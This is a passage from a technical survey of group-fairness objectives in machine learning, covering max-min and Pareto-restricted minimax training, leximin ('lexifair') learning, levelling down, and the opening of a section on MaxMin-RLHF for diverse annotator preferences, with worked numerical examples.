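A max-min rule guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, so it can rank two models equally even if one dominates the other, meaning that the dominant model is better for some group and worse for none. Suppose one model has losses of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 for three groups, and a second has losses of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28. The first dominates the second, but the rule ranks them equally because both have a worst-group loss of 0.30.

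### How training gets stuck

An invented model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, produces exactly these numbers:

$$R_1 = 0.30 + a^2, \quad R_2 = 0.10 + a^2 + 0.15(1-b)^2, \quad R_3 = 0.20 + a^2 + 0.08(1-b)^2.$$

The parameter $b$ could be the coefficient of a medical test that nobody in group 1 takes. Setting $a = 0$ is best for everyone and leaves group 1 with an irreducible loss of 0.30. Setting $b = 1$ then gives the losses of the first model, and $b = 0$ gives those of the second. Group 1 has the highest loss for every $b$ between 0 and 1, so all these values solve the max-min problem.

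A method that trained only on the worst group would never move $b$ away from 0, because $b$ has no effect on group 1's loss. Group DRO's smoothed weights move $b$ toward 1 at first, since groups 2 and 3 start with some weight. But their weights shrink exponentially relative to group 1's, so $b$ stops short of 1. The remaining gap depends on how fast the weights change compared with the model.

To check whether a trained model leaves some groups needlessly worse off, a designer can cap every group's loss at its current level and minimize the average loss under those caps. If the average falls, the new model is better for at least one group and worse for none, so the original was Pareto dominated.

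### When strict convexity removes the problem

Han and colleagues prove that if the loss is strictly convex and the set of models is convex and compact, every weakly Pareto-optimal list of losses is also strongly Pareto optimal. To see why, suppose model B is better than model A for one group and no worse for the others. Because the losses are strictly convex, the model halfway between them has a loss below the average of theirs in every group, and therefore below A's in every group. So A is not weakly Pareto optimal.

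The argument fails in the three-group example because group 1's loss doesn't change with $b$, so it is still 0.30 halfway between $b = 0$ and $b = 1$. A loss that is strictly convex in the predictions, such as squared error, doesn't help if two models differ only on cases that never occur in group 1.

Adding an $\ell_2$ penalty makes any convex loss strictly convex, but this can satisfy the theorem without helping any group. Suppose the designer adds $0.0001(a^2 + b^2)$ to every group's loss. Group 1's penalized loss is then lowest at $b = 0$, which becomes the only max-min solution and leaves groups 2 and 3 with losses of 0.25 and 0.28. This solution is strongly Pareto optimal only because raising $b$ to 1 would increase group 1's penalized loss by 0.0001, even though it would lower the other two groups' losses by about 0.15 and 0.08. Strict convexity therefore rules out exact ties, but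 the max-min solution can still leave some groups much worse off to avoid a tiny increase in another group's loss.

Deep networks don't meet the condition in any case. Swapping two hidden units leaves all predictions unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped parameters usually gives a different and worse network, so the loss is not convex in the parameters. Networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly also have many directions in which the training loss is flat.

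### Choosing only among undominated models

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add the missing requirement to the objective. The Pareto front $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of models that no other model dominates, and their rule is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{P}} \max_g R_g(f).$$

This excludes the model with losses of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28.

Nobody can list every point on a neural network's Pareto front, so researchers find points on it by weighting the groups' risks. A model that minimizes $\sum_g \mu_g R_g(f)$ with every weight positive is on the front, because any model that dominated it would have a lower weighted loss. Even tiny weights are enough. In the unpenalized example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give $b = 1$ exactly.

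If the losses and the set of models are convex, each model on the front also comes from some set of weights, although a few weights may have to be zero, as with the coin-flip client. Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks can meet this condition because a large enough network can match the average of two other networks' predictions. This argument doesn't extend to the networks' parameters, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best network for given weights.

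Their algorithm, APStar, searches for the weights as follows:

1. Train a model on the weighted loss and record its worst-group loss.
2. Find the groups whose loss under the latest model is at or above the lowest worst-group loss so far.
3. Shift the weights toward those groups and train again.
4. Keep the new model if its worst-group loss is a new low.

If $v$ divides a total weight of 1 equally among the groups found in step 2, the new weights are proportional to

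$$\alpha\mu + \frac{1-\alpha}{K}\,v.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The counter $K$ starts at 1 and grows each round, which makes the shifts smaller, but the algorithm can reduce $K$ after a new low.

In the two-group example from the first section, equal weights give $t = 2$ and losses of 1 and 4. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 1$, the first shift halves group 1's weight to 0.25, and the losses become 2.25 and 3.25. If $K$ returns to 1, the second shift halves the weight again, to 0.125, and both losses are 3.06. This is the max-min solution, though the search lands on it exactly only by luck. A third shift of the same size would raise the worst loss to 3.39, so the algorithm would keep the second model.

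A group's weight never reaches zero if it starts out positive, so every model that APStar trains is on the Pareto front, provided that each training run finds the minimum. APStar needs a new training run for every set of weights.

Sometimes a single model is ideal for every group, so the groups' interests don't conflict. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this happens when knowing a person's group wouldn't improve predictions made from the inputs, or when the inputs already reveal the group. The groups' losses can still differ because some groups' data are noisier. Equalizing the losses would then make some groups worse off without helping any other group.

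### What the experiments tested

In their main experiment, Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes in the MIMIC-III hospital dataset. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The groups ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the data. The last row of the table shows the effect of adjusting the minimax model's predictions afterwards to equalize accuracy. Accuracies are in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

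| Method | All patients | Worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto fairness | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto fairness, then equalized | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Average-loss training looks accurate because most patients survive. Equal sampling provided most of the improvement in the worst group, as reweighting did for group DRO on images. The minimax method improved the worst group by another 5.8 points but lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points. Equalizing the groups afterwards narrowed the gap between them but did not help the worst group.

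They also classified skin lesions, with the seven diagnoses as the groups. The worst group's Brier score, a squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 1.38 with average-loss training, 0.64 with equal sampling and 0.56 with the minimax method. The average scores over all images, in the same order, rose from 0.31 to 0.41 to 0.49. On the Adult income data, the minimax method lowered men's cross-entropy from 0.411 to 0.395 and left women's at 0.204. The differences on a German credit dataset were within the margin of error.

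None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the Pareto restriction. They show that the method can improve the worst group, but not that an ordinary max-min method would have stopped at a dominated model.

### Capping every group's error

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) breaks ties by average error. Its basic algorithm, MinimaxFair, updates the weights much as group DRO does, but fits a complete model under the current weights in every round. It outputs a model chosen at random from all the rounds.

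Randomizing between models can achieve expected losses that no single model does. In the earlier example with three models whose losses were (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0), a coin flip between the first and third gives each group an expected loss of 0.5. But whichever model the coin flip selects, one group has a loss of 1.

A second, relaxed version limits every group's error to a cap $\gamma$ and minimizes the average:

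$$\min_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_g(f) \le \gamma \text{ for every } g,$$

where $R$ is the average error over everyone. If $\gamma$ is the lowest achievable worst-group error, the result is the max-min solution with the lowest average error. No model can dominate it, because a dominating model would also respect the cap and would have a lower average. The same is true for higher caps.

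A slightly higher cap also avoids sacrifices that achieve almost nothing. In the penalized example, raising $\gamma$ from 0.30 to 0.3001 lets $b$ rise almost to 1. Diana and colleagues give a more practical case from COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, where they capped each group's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend. Predicting that nobody will reoffend meets a cap of zero, but gives an overall error of 0.44. Raising the cap to 0.05 reduced the error to 0.39.

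The theoretical guarantees can require a lot of computation. For four groups and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is about 277 model fits for MinimaxFair and about 16.6 million for the relaxed version. Both bounds assume that every fit finds the exact minimum, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers.

Breaking ties by average error favors large groups. Suppose two models have group losses of (0.30, 0.10, 0.20) and (0.30, 0.05, 0.27), so neither dominates the other. The second has the lower average error if group 2 is much larger than group 3. Leximin selects the first because its second-highest group loss is lower. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) adapts leximin to training.

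The evidence on how much max-min leaves groups needlessly worse off in practice is indirect. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit paper, reports that existing minimax methods have indistinguishable accuracy and differ only in how fast they converge. This suggests that the Pareto restriction made little difference on the usual datasets, although similar headline accuracies could hide a loss in one of the middle groups. The 2026 census experiments by Han and colleagues don't show how often such losses occur, because they used two groups and linear regression with squared error, where strict convexity already rules out dominated solutions.

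### Levelling down

Many fairness methods aim for equal results across groups instead of the best result for the worst-off group. Martinez and colleagues show that the two aims agree if some model on the Pareto front gives every group the same loss, because that model is then the max-min solution. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result that needs only weak Pareto optimality. If no such model exists, equalizing losses leaves some groups worse off than they need to be. In the three-group example, no model can bring the worst loss below 0.30, so equal losses would have to be at least 0.30. This would raise the losses of groups 2 and 3 from 0.10 and 0.20 without lowering group 1's.

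Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticize this as levelling down. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients as high risk and accepting more false alarms. At some point, flagging more would reduce accuracy too much, and the only way left to close the gap is to flag fewer white patients, which leaves more of their cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

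Levelling down results from pursuing equality and accuracy together. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to close a gap is usually to change such predictions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They concede that they cannot tell from these runs whether the better-off group's loss was avoidable.

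The philosophical objection to levelling down is that, if only equality matters, a situation in which everyone is equally badly off is better than one in which some people are well off. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by also valuing welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that, on that view, levelling down needs another benefit to justify it, such as less stigma, and that fairness researchers do not measure such benefits.

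In image recognition, the results can be worse than the cancer example suggests. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over 13 labels such as "smiling". Each cell gives the unmodified model's result, then the fairness method's. The last column is the gap between the groups, in percentage points, in the share of actual positives that the model found.

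| Method | Accuracy, better-off group | Accuracy, worse-off group | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 93.7 → 93.4 | 89.5 → 89.1 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Adversarial training | 93.7 → 93.2 | 89.5 → 88.1 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Synthetic images | 94.5 → 94.0 | 90.1 → 89.9 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.5 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 87.9 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | 93.9 → 90.4 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

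All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-off group. Some of the drops are small enough to be noise, but the penalty lowered that group's accuracy by 2.3 points and FairMixup lowered it by 5.1. The penalty barely changed the better-off group's accuracy, so it widened the accuracy gap while narrowing the gap in true positive rates.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute the problem to the network's near-perfect fit to the training data, which also left group DRO little to correct. A method can still improve its fairness score on new data by making the network less accurate, because a model that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group.

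### How far the objection applies to max-min

Raising a better-off group's loss cannot by itself improve a max-min objective, so a max-min rule has no tendency to level down. Diana and colleagues compared a max-min model with an equal-error model on the COMPAS training data. Group error rates were between about 0.295 and 0.325 under the max-min model, and 0.38 to 0.39 in every group under the equal-error model. When they predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalizing errors raised them for autumn and winter and left them unchanged for spring and summer.

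However, a max-min rule does not prevent levelling down either. Losses of (0.30, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.10, 0.20) have the same worst-group loss, so the equalized result is also a max-min solution. The Pareto restriction and the average-error tie-break both exclude it.

Max-min can also require large losses for some groups in exchange for small gains for the worst-off group. The worst-off group does benefit, so this is not levelling down, but the losses may be hard to justify to the people who bear them. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum share of cancers detected. This resembles the cap in the relaxed rule, except that the minimum comes from a judgment about acceptable harm. Once every group meets the minimum, the designer no longer has to make other groups worse off to help the worst-off one.

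Both minimax methods compare raw losses without a baseline, so a group with noisy data can still have the highest loss. When it does, the Pareto restriction improves results for the other groups only as far as possible without raising that group's loss.

Max-min training can raise the worst-off group's results if it uses data that the network has not already fitted. Zietlow and colleagues generated extra training images for whichever group did worst on held-out data. They tested this with four groups, defined by sex and label, and about 160,000 training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Generating extra images without targeting the worst group left its accuracy at 61.8%.

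## Lexicographically fair learning: protecting the second-worst group

In *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), Diana and colleagues worked out how to train a model by leximin instead of breaking ties by average error. They call a model lexifair if it satisfies this rule.

### The recursive definition

Write $R_{(j)}(f)$ for the $j$th highest group loss under model $f$, and let $\mathcal{F}_0$ contain every available model. At each level $j$, the definition finds the lowest achievable value of this loss and keeps only the models that reach it:

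$$\gamma_j = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{j-1}} R_{(j)}(f), \qquad \mathcal{F}_j = \{f \in \mathcal{F}_{j-1} : R_{(j)}(f) = \gamma_j\}.$$

A model is lexifair if it is still in the set after the last level. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Losses from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 |
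| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31, 0.05, 0.05 |

The first level removes D, the second removes B and the third removes C, which leaves A. A Pareto restriction would also have excluded C, because A dominates it, but would have kept B, which is better than A for group 3.

If the designer can choose a model at random, using A two thirds of the time and B one third gives expected losses of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. Leximin ranks this mixture above A alone. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple interpretation of the rule when such mixtures are available: any change that helps one group must hurt a group that is worse off.

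A designer could avoid these conflicts by training a separate model for each group. Diana and colleagues give three reasons not to. Groups defined by race, sex and age overlap, so several models would apply to the same person. Using group membership to make a prediction may be illegal. And a small group can benefit from what a shared model learns from everyone else's data.

### How a small measurement error changes the answer

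In practice, a designer has to estimate the lowest achievable worst-group loss from a finite sample. Diana and colleagues found that a tiny error in this estimate can change the result a lot. In a numerical version of their example, the designer can randomize between two classifiers, one with error rates of 0.300, 0.300 and 0 in three groups, and another with 0.302, 0 and 0.300.

| Estimate of the lowest worst-group error | Share of second classifier | Errors (1, 2, 3) |
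|---|---|---|
| 0.3000 (correct) | 0% | 0.3000, 0.300, 0 |
| 0.3001 | 5% | 0.3001, 0.285, 0.015 |
| 0.3010 | 50% | 0.3010, 0.150, 0.150 |

Only the first classifier achieves a worst-group error of 0.300, so it is the lexifair choice. But if the designer measures that error as 0.301, mixtures with up to half of the second classifier are also allowed, and the even mixture has the lowest second-highest error. Choosing it lowers the second-highest error from 0.300 to 0.150 and raises group 3's error from 0 to 0.150. An error rate near 0.3 measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of almost 0.005, so a mistake of 0.001 is ordinary.

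The obvious definition of approximate lexifairness requires each sorted loss to be within some tolerance $\alpha$ of its exact lexifair value. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the even mixture fails this test badly, although the designer's only mistake was to overestimate the first loss by 0.001.

Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, studied when enough precision removes this problem. They call a set of achievable results lexicographically stable if solving each level accurately enough always brings the final answer as close as desired to the exact one. Every convex polytope (the set of all mixtures of finitely many points) is stable. The two-classifier example is therefore stable, but keeping group 3's error below 0.01 would require estimating the worst-group error to within about 0.00007.

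When the set of achievable outcomes has a curved boundary, the leximin solution can be unstable however precise the solver is. In one example, three parties have utilities $x_1$ between $-1$ and 0 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 1, subject to $x_1(x_3 - 1) \ge x_2^2$. The leximin solution is $(0, 0, 1)$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ at each level, a solver can return $(-\varepsilon^2, \varepsilon/2, 3/4)$, which is $(-0.0001, 0.005, 0.75)$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, this result leaves the third party at 0.75 instead of 1. Randomized classifiers evaluated on a finite dataset always produce a polytope, which has flat faces, because each deterministic classifier has only finitely many possible error rates. Linear regression with squared error generally does not produce a polytope.

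### A more forgiving definition

To avoid the instability, Diana and colleagues compare a model with the best that was possible after similar small errors at the earlier levels. Each model $f$ gets a slack $\epsilon_j(f)$ of at most $\alpha$ at level $j$. The set $\mathcal{F}^{\epsilon}_j$ keeps the models from $\mathcal{F}^{\epsilon}_{j-1}$ whose $j$th highest loss is within their slack of the lowest. A model is approximately lexifair for the first $\ell$ levels if, for some choice of slacks, every level $j \le \ell$ satisfies

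$$R_{(j)}(f) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}^{\epsilon}_{j-1}} R_{(j)}(h) + \epsilon_j(f) + \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, both the first classifier and the even mixture pass. The definition is therefore achievable but quite weak, since it allows group 3 an error of either 0 or 0.150. Henzinger and colleagues propose a stricter version and show that the algorithms of Diana and colleagues already satisfy it.

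A limit on the second-highest loss also makes optimization harder because it isn't convex. If two classifiers have errors of $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, the second-highest error is 0 for each but 0.25 for an even mixture. Diana and colleagues therefore limit the sum of the $j$ highest losses, $S_j(f) = R_{(1)}(f) + \cdots + R_{(j)}(f)$. This sum is the largest total loss over all sets of $j$ groups, so it is convex whenever the losses are. For model A, the limits are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. No permitted model has a worst loss below 0.30, so if the two highest losses sum to at most 0.50, the second is at most 0.20. The two definitions select the same models when there is no slack, but their exact relationship with slack is unknown.

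### Training as a game

Limiting the total for every set of groups takes $2^m - 1$ constraints for $m$ groups, more than a million for 20 groups. The algorithm of Diana and colleagues never has to list them. It works through the levels in order, and treats each level as a game between a learner, who controls the model and a provisional limit $\eta_j$ for that level, and an auditor, who penalizes violations. For regression, each round has three steps:

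1. The auditor sorts the group losses and compares the running totals with the limits.
2. The auditor puts a fixed penalty weight $B$ on the set of groups whose total exceeds its limit by the most, or no weight if every total is within its limit.
3. The learner takes a gradient step to lower those groups' losses, all equally weighted. It also raises $\eta_j$ if that was the limit violated, and otherwise lowers it.

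For example, at level 2 the first limit might be 0.30 and the provisional second limit 0.52. If the current losses are 0.31, 0.15 and 0.24, the running totals, starting from the largest loss, are 0.31 and 0.55, which exceed the limits by 0.01 and 0.03. The auditor penalizes groups 1 and 3, and the learner lowers their losses and raises the provisional limit. Group 2 does not affect this step.

The algorithm returns the average of the parameters over all rounds. In classification, error rates are not convex in a model's parameters, so the learner randomizes among classifiers instead. In each round it adds random noise to the cost of misclassifying each example and runs an ordinary training procedure with the noisy costs. The paper proves that both versions work but contains no experiments.

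Diana and colleagues also prove that approximate lexifairness carries over to new data. Suppose every model's training loss in every group is within $\beta$ of its true loss. Then a model that satisfies the sum-based definition with tolerance $\alpha$ on the sample also satisfies it on the population with tolerance $\alpha + 2\ell\beta$, where $\ell$ is the number of levels. With three levels, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the tolerance grows to 0.08. The number of examples needed in the smallest group grows with the square of the number of levels, so protecting ten levels instead of one takes about 100 times as many. Because the sum-based definition is forgiving, the theorem does not guarantee that the losses will be close to the exact lexifair ones.

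### Minimizing a sum of exponentials

A second route to leximin handles all the levels at once by minimizing

$$\sum_{g=1}^m \exp\left(c\,R_g(f)\right)$$

for a large constant $c$. The highest loss then dominates the sum, and among models that tie on it, the second-highest loss matters most. For models A and D, the sums are:

| $c$ | Model A (0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | Model D (0.31, 0.05, 0.05) | Lower sum |
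|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.47 | D |
| 10 | 30.2 | 25.5 | D |
| 100 | $1.07 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.90 \times 10^{13}$ | A |

The preference switches at about $c = 17$. For very small $c$, the rule minimizes the plain sum of the group losses.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that as $c$ grows, the minimizer converges to the leximin solution whenever the set of achievable results is stable. Without stability, it may not converge. For eight or more parties, they construct a set of two connected line segments where the best-off party's utility under the exact minimizer stays at least half a unit below its leximin value for every $c \ge 2$. In this set, a tiny loss for the worst-off party produces tiny gains for many others and a large loss for the best-off party.

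The speed of convergence also depends on a group's rank. For an exact minimizer, the two highest losses exceed their lexifair values by at most $\log(m)/c$, whether or not the set is stable. This is about 0.023 for ten groups at $c = 100$. From the third-highest loss on, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even on a single line segment. One of their examples, converted to losses, consists of all mixtures of $(0.999, 0.999, 0)$ and $(1, 1/3, 1/3)$. Leximin selects the first end of the segment. The minimizers are:

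| $c$ | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.674 | 0.163 |
| 100 | 0.9991 | 0.934 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.993 | 0.003 |

Group 3's loss exceeds its lexifair value by about $3.3/c$. If group 1's loss differed between the ends of the segment by only $10^{-12}$ instead of 0.001, the excess would rise to about $14/c$. In this example, at least, convergence is very slow only when the tie is extremely close, so the theorem is less worrying in practice than it first appears.

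Group DRO also raises group weights exponentially, but it may not find leximin solutions by itself. Abernethy and colleagues cite Syed's 2010 result that multiplicative weights, a closely related algorithm, can fail to find them with a constant step size. They show that with a step size of $c/t$ in round $t$, the algorithm minimizes the exponential sum and therefore approaches the leximin solution of a polytope when $c$ is large. Their version computes an exact best response in each round, which a neural network cannot do.

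### The cost of more groups

Solving the levels one at a time means one optimization problem per group, and the later problems are harder. For regression, the number of rounds that Diana and colleagues prescribe at level $j$ is

$$T_j = \frac{4j^2(GD + M)^2(2\alpha + jM)^2}{\alpha^4},$$

where $M$ bounds the loss, $G$ bounds its gradient and $D$ is the diameter of the parameter set. If $M$ and $GD$ are both 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, this is about 3 million rounds for the first level, 221 million for the third and 26 billion for the tenth. Halving the tolerance multiplies these numbers by nearly 16. The classification bound is far worse. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them in the smallest group, it comes to about 50 trillion rounds for the first level alone, each with many calls to a training procedure. These are worst-case bounds, and a practical implementation would stop much earlier,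 but without the guarantee.

The exponential sum needs only one training run, but a large $c$ causes problems. With ten groups, the bound requires $c \approx 230$ to bring the two highest losses within 0.01 of their lexifair values. A group whose loss is 0.1 below the worst then gets about a ten-billionth of the worst group's weight. That weight would have almost no effect with the noisy gradients of ordinary neural-network training, so the second-worst group would get little of the protection leximin is supposed to provide.

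Theoretical results outside machine learning are more encouraging. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find a leximin lottery over outcomes using only a procedure that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. If the procedure guarantees a fraction $\alpha$ of the best sum, the lottery is leximin up to the same fraction. In machine learning, the procedure would correspond to a training run with fixed group weights, and the lottery to a random choice among models.

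However, their definition of approximation is lenient. A lottery qualifies if leximin ranks it at least as high as every alternative after the alternative's utilities are multiplied by $\alpha$. Suppose the leximin utilities are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.99$. A lottery that gives everyone 0.499 qualifies because its lowest utility exceeds 0.495, which settles the comparison. The third party gets about half of what exact leximin would give it.

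An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Leximin Approximation* (2023), turns an approximate solver for a single objective into an approximate leximin solver. If the original solver achieves 90% of the optimum, the leximin guarantee is about 89%, regardless of the number of objectives. Abernethy and colleagues explain that the apparent conflict with the instability results arises because the two papers define closeness differently.

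Stopping after two stages takes less computation. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (2021) first minimizes the worst client's loss, then improves the other clients while holding that loss at its minimum. The number of stages doesn't grow with the number of clients, but the second-worst client gets no special priority.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

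Nobody appears to have trained a large neural network or a language model to be lexifair across groups. Theorists have considered leximin for language models that learn from several parties. Earlier work that Abernethy and colleagues cite uses leximin to analyze what networks learn when they minimize an exponential loss, but there it applies to the model's predictions on single examples rather than to group losses.

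Recent work in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to collect rewards, uses either simpler or softer rules than leximin. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, which is only the first level of leximin, even when there are exponentially many overlapping groups.

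Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reject pure max-min because it often gives inefficient results. They use the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts the parties' utilities from lowest to highest and adds them up with positive, strictly decreasing weights. In terms of losses, the rule minimizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^m \omega_j R_{(j)}(f), \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \cdots > \omega_m > 0.$$

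Since every weight is positive, no other model can dominate the solution. The second-worst group has more influence than the third, but even the worst-off group does not have absolute priority. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, model D has a lower weighted loss than model A (0.206 against 0.25). With weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, A has the lower loss (0.294 against 0.297). The objective is a positive combination of the sums $S_j$, with coefficients $\omega_j - \omega_{j+1}$ (taking $\omega_{m+1}$ as zero). It is therefore convex whenever the losses are, and a designer can minimize it in one training run instead of one per level.

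Siddique and colleagues train a single network to produce policies for a range of weights. They also let policies randomize or take account of the rewards each party has already received, so that a party that has done badly can get more later. In three test domains, their methods gave fairer results than existing multi-objective methods. This is probably the closest deep learning has come to leximin, but it is a different rule, and the researchers chose it partly because it balances efficiency with equity.

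### Tiny gains and the choice of scale

Leximin ranked model D below A because D's worst loss was 0.01 higher, although D's losses for the other two groups were much lower. In a starker example from Henzinger and colleagues, leximin ranks a utility of 0.01 for every group above a utility of 0 for one group and 1 for all the others. Plain max-min gives the same ranking, so the objection isn't specific to leximin. But leximin also applies this strict priority at every later level, where a tiny gain for the second-worst group can outweigh any loss to the groups above it.

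Henzinger and colleagues suggest that an approximate rule may therefore be better than the exact one, and define a version of leximin that ignores insignificant differences in utility. The simplest such rule would keep every model whose worst-group loss is within, say, 0.02 of the lowest, and then minimize the second-highest loss among them. It would select D, but it could also raise the worst group's loss by 0.02 to lower the second-worst group's by 0.001, which is just as hard to defend. The Gini weights and a moderate value of $c$ avoid such thresholds because they account for the size of every gain and loss.

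Some apparent trade-offs of this kind come from the utility scale. If the four models in the first table are the only options, the groups' lowest achievable losses are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. Applied to regrets, leximin chooses D, whose regrets are 0.01, 0 and 0, over A, whose regrets are 0, 0.05 and 0.15. The version that Han and colleagues apply to relative improvement would also choose D if every group had a baseline loss of 0.50. Leximin chooses A if it is applied to raw losses, which Diana and colleagues use, or to gains over that baseline. Changing the scale can change which groups get priority, but the priority remains absolute. With regrets, leximin would still prefer $(0.100, 0.100, 0.100)$ to $(0.101, 0, 0)$.

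## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-off annotators

The methods so far mostly measure how well a model serves a group by comparing its predictions with recorded answers. A request for advice usually has no correct answer, so chatbot developers ask people, called annotators, which of two replies they prefer. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to these preferences. It sorts annotators into clusters with similar tastes, estimates a separate score for each cluster, and trains one language model for whichever cluster currently has the lowest score.

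### From pairwise choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. The resulting model is called the reference policy. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, a network that assigns each response a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* covers a simpler last step, in which developers use the scores to select better training examples.

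The reward model relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is 1 unit higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that is 2 units higher wins 88%. Developers fit $r$ by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

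$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

The last step maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

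$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 2 and 0, the better one ends up with 88% at $\beta = 1$, 98% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 62% at $\beta = 4$.

### One reward for two tastes

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's choices. In a hypothetical example, 80% of annotators choose response A over response B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B over A just as reliably. A then wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.05 units above B. A model fitted only to the majority would score A 2.20 units above B, and one fitted only to the minority would score it 2.20 units below. The pooled model therefore favors A, though less strongly than the majority does, and its scores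 don't show that a fifth of the annotators prefer B.

Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a general result. They measure how much two groups disagree by total variation distance, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the groups' choice probabilities. In the example, the minority is 0.8 away from the majority and 0.64 away from the pooled choices, which is 0.8 times the majority's share of the annotators. For a reward that is linear in some features of the response, with parameters $\phi^*$ for the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ for group $u$, they prove that

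$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}.$$

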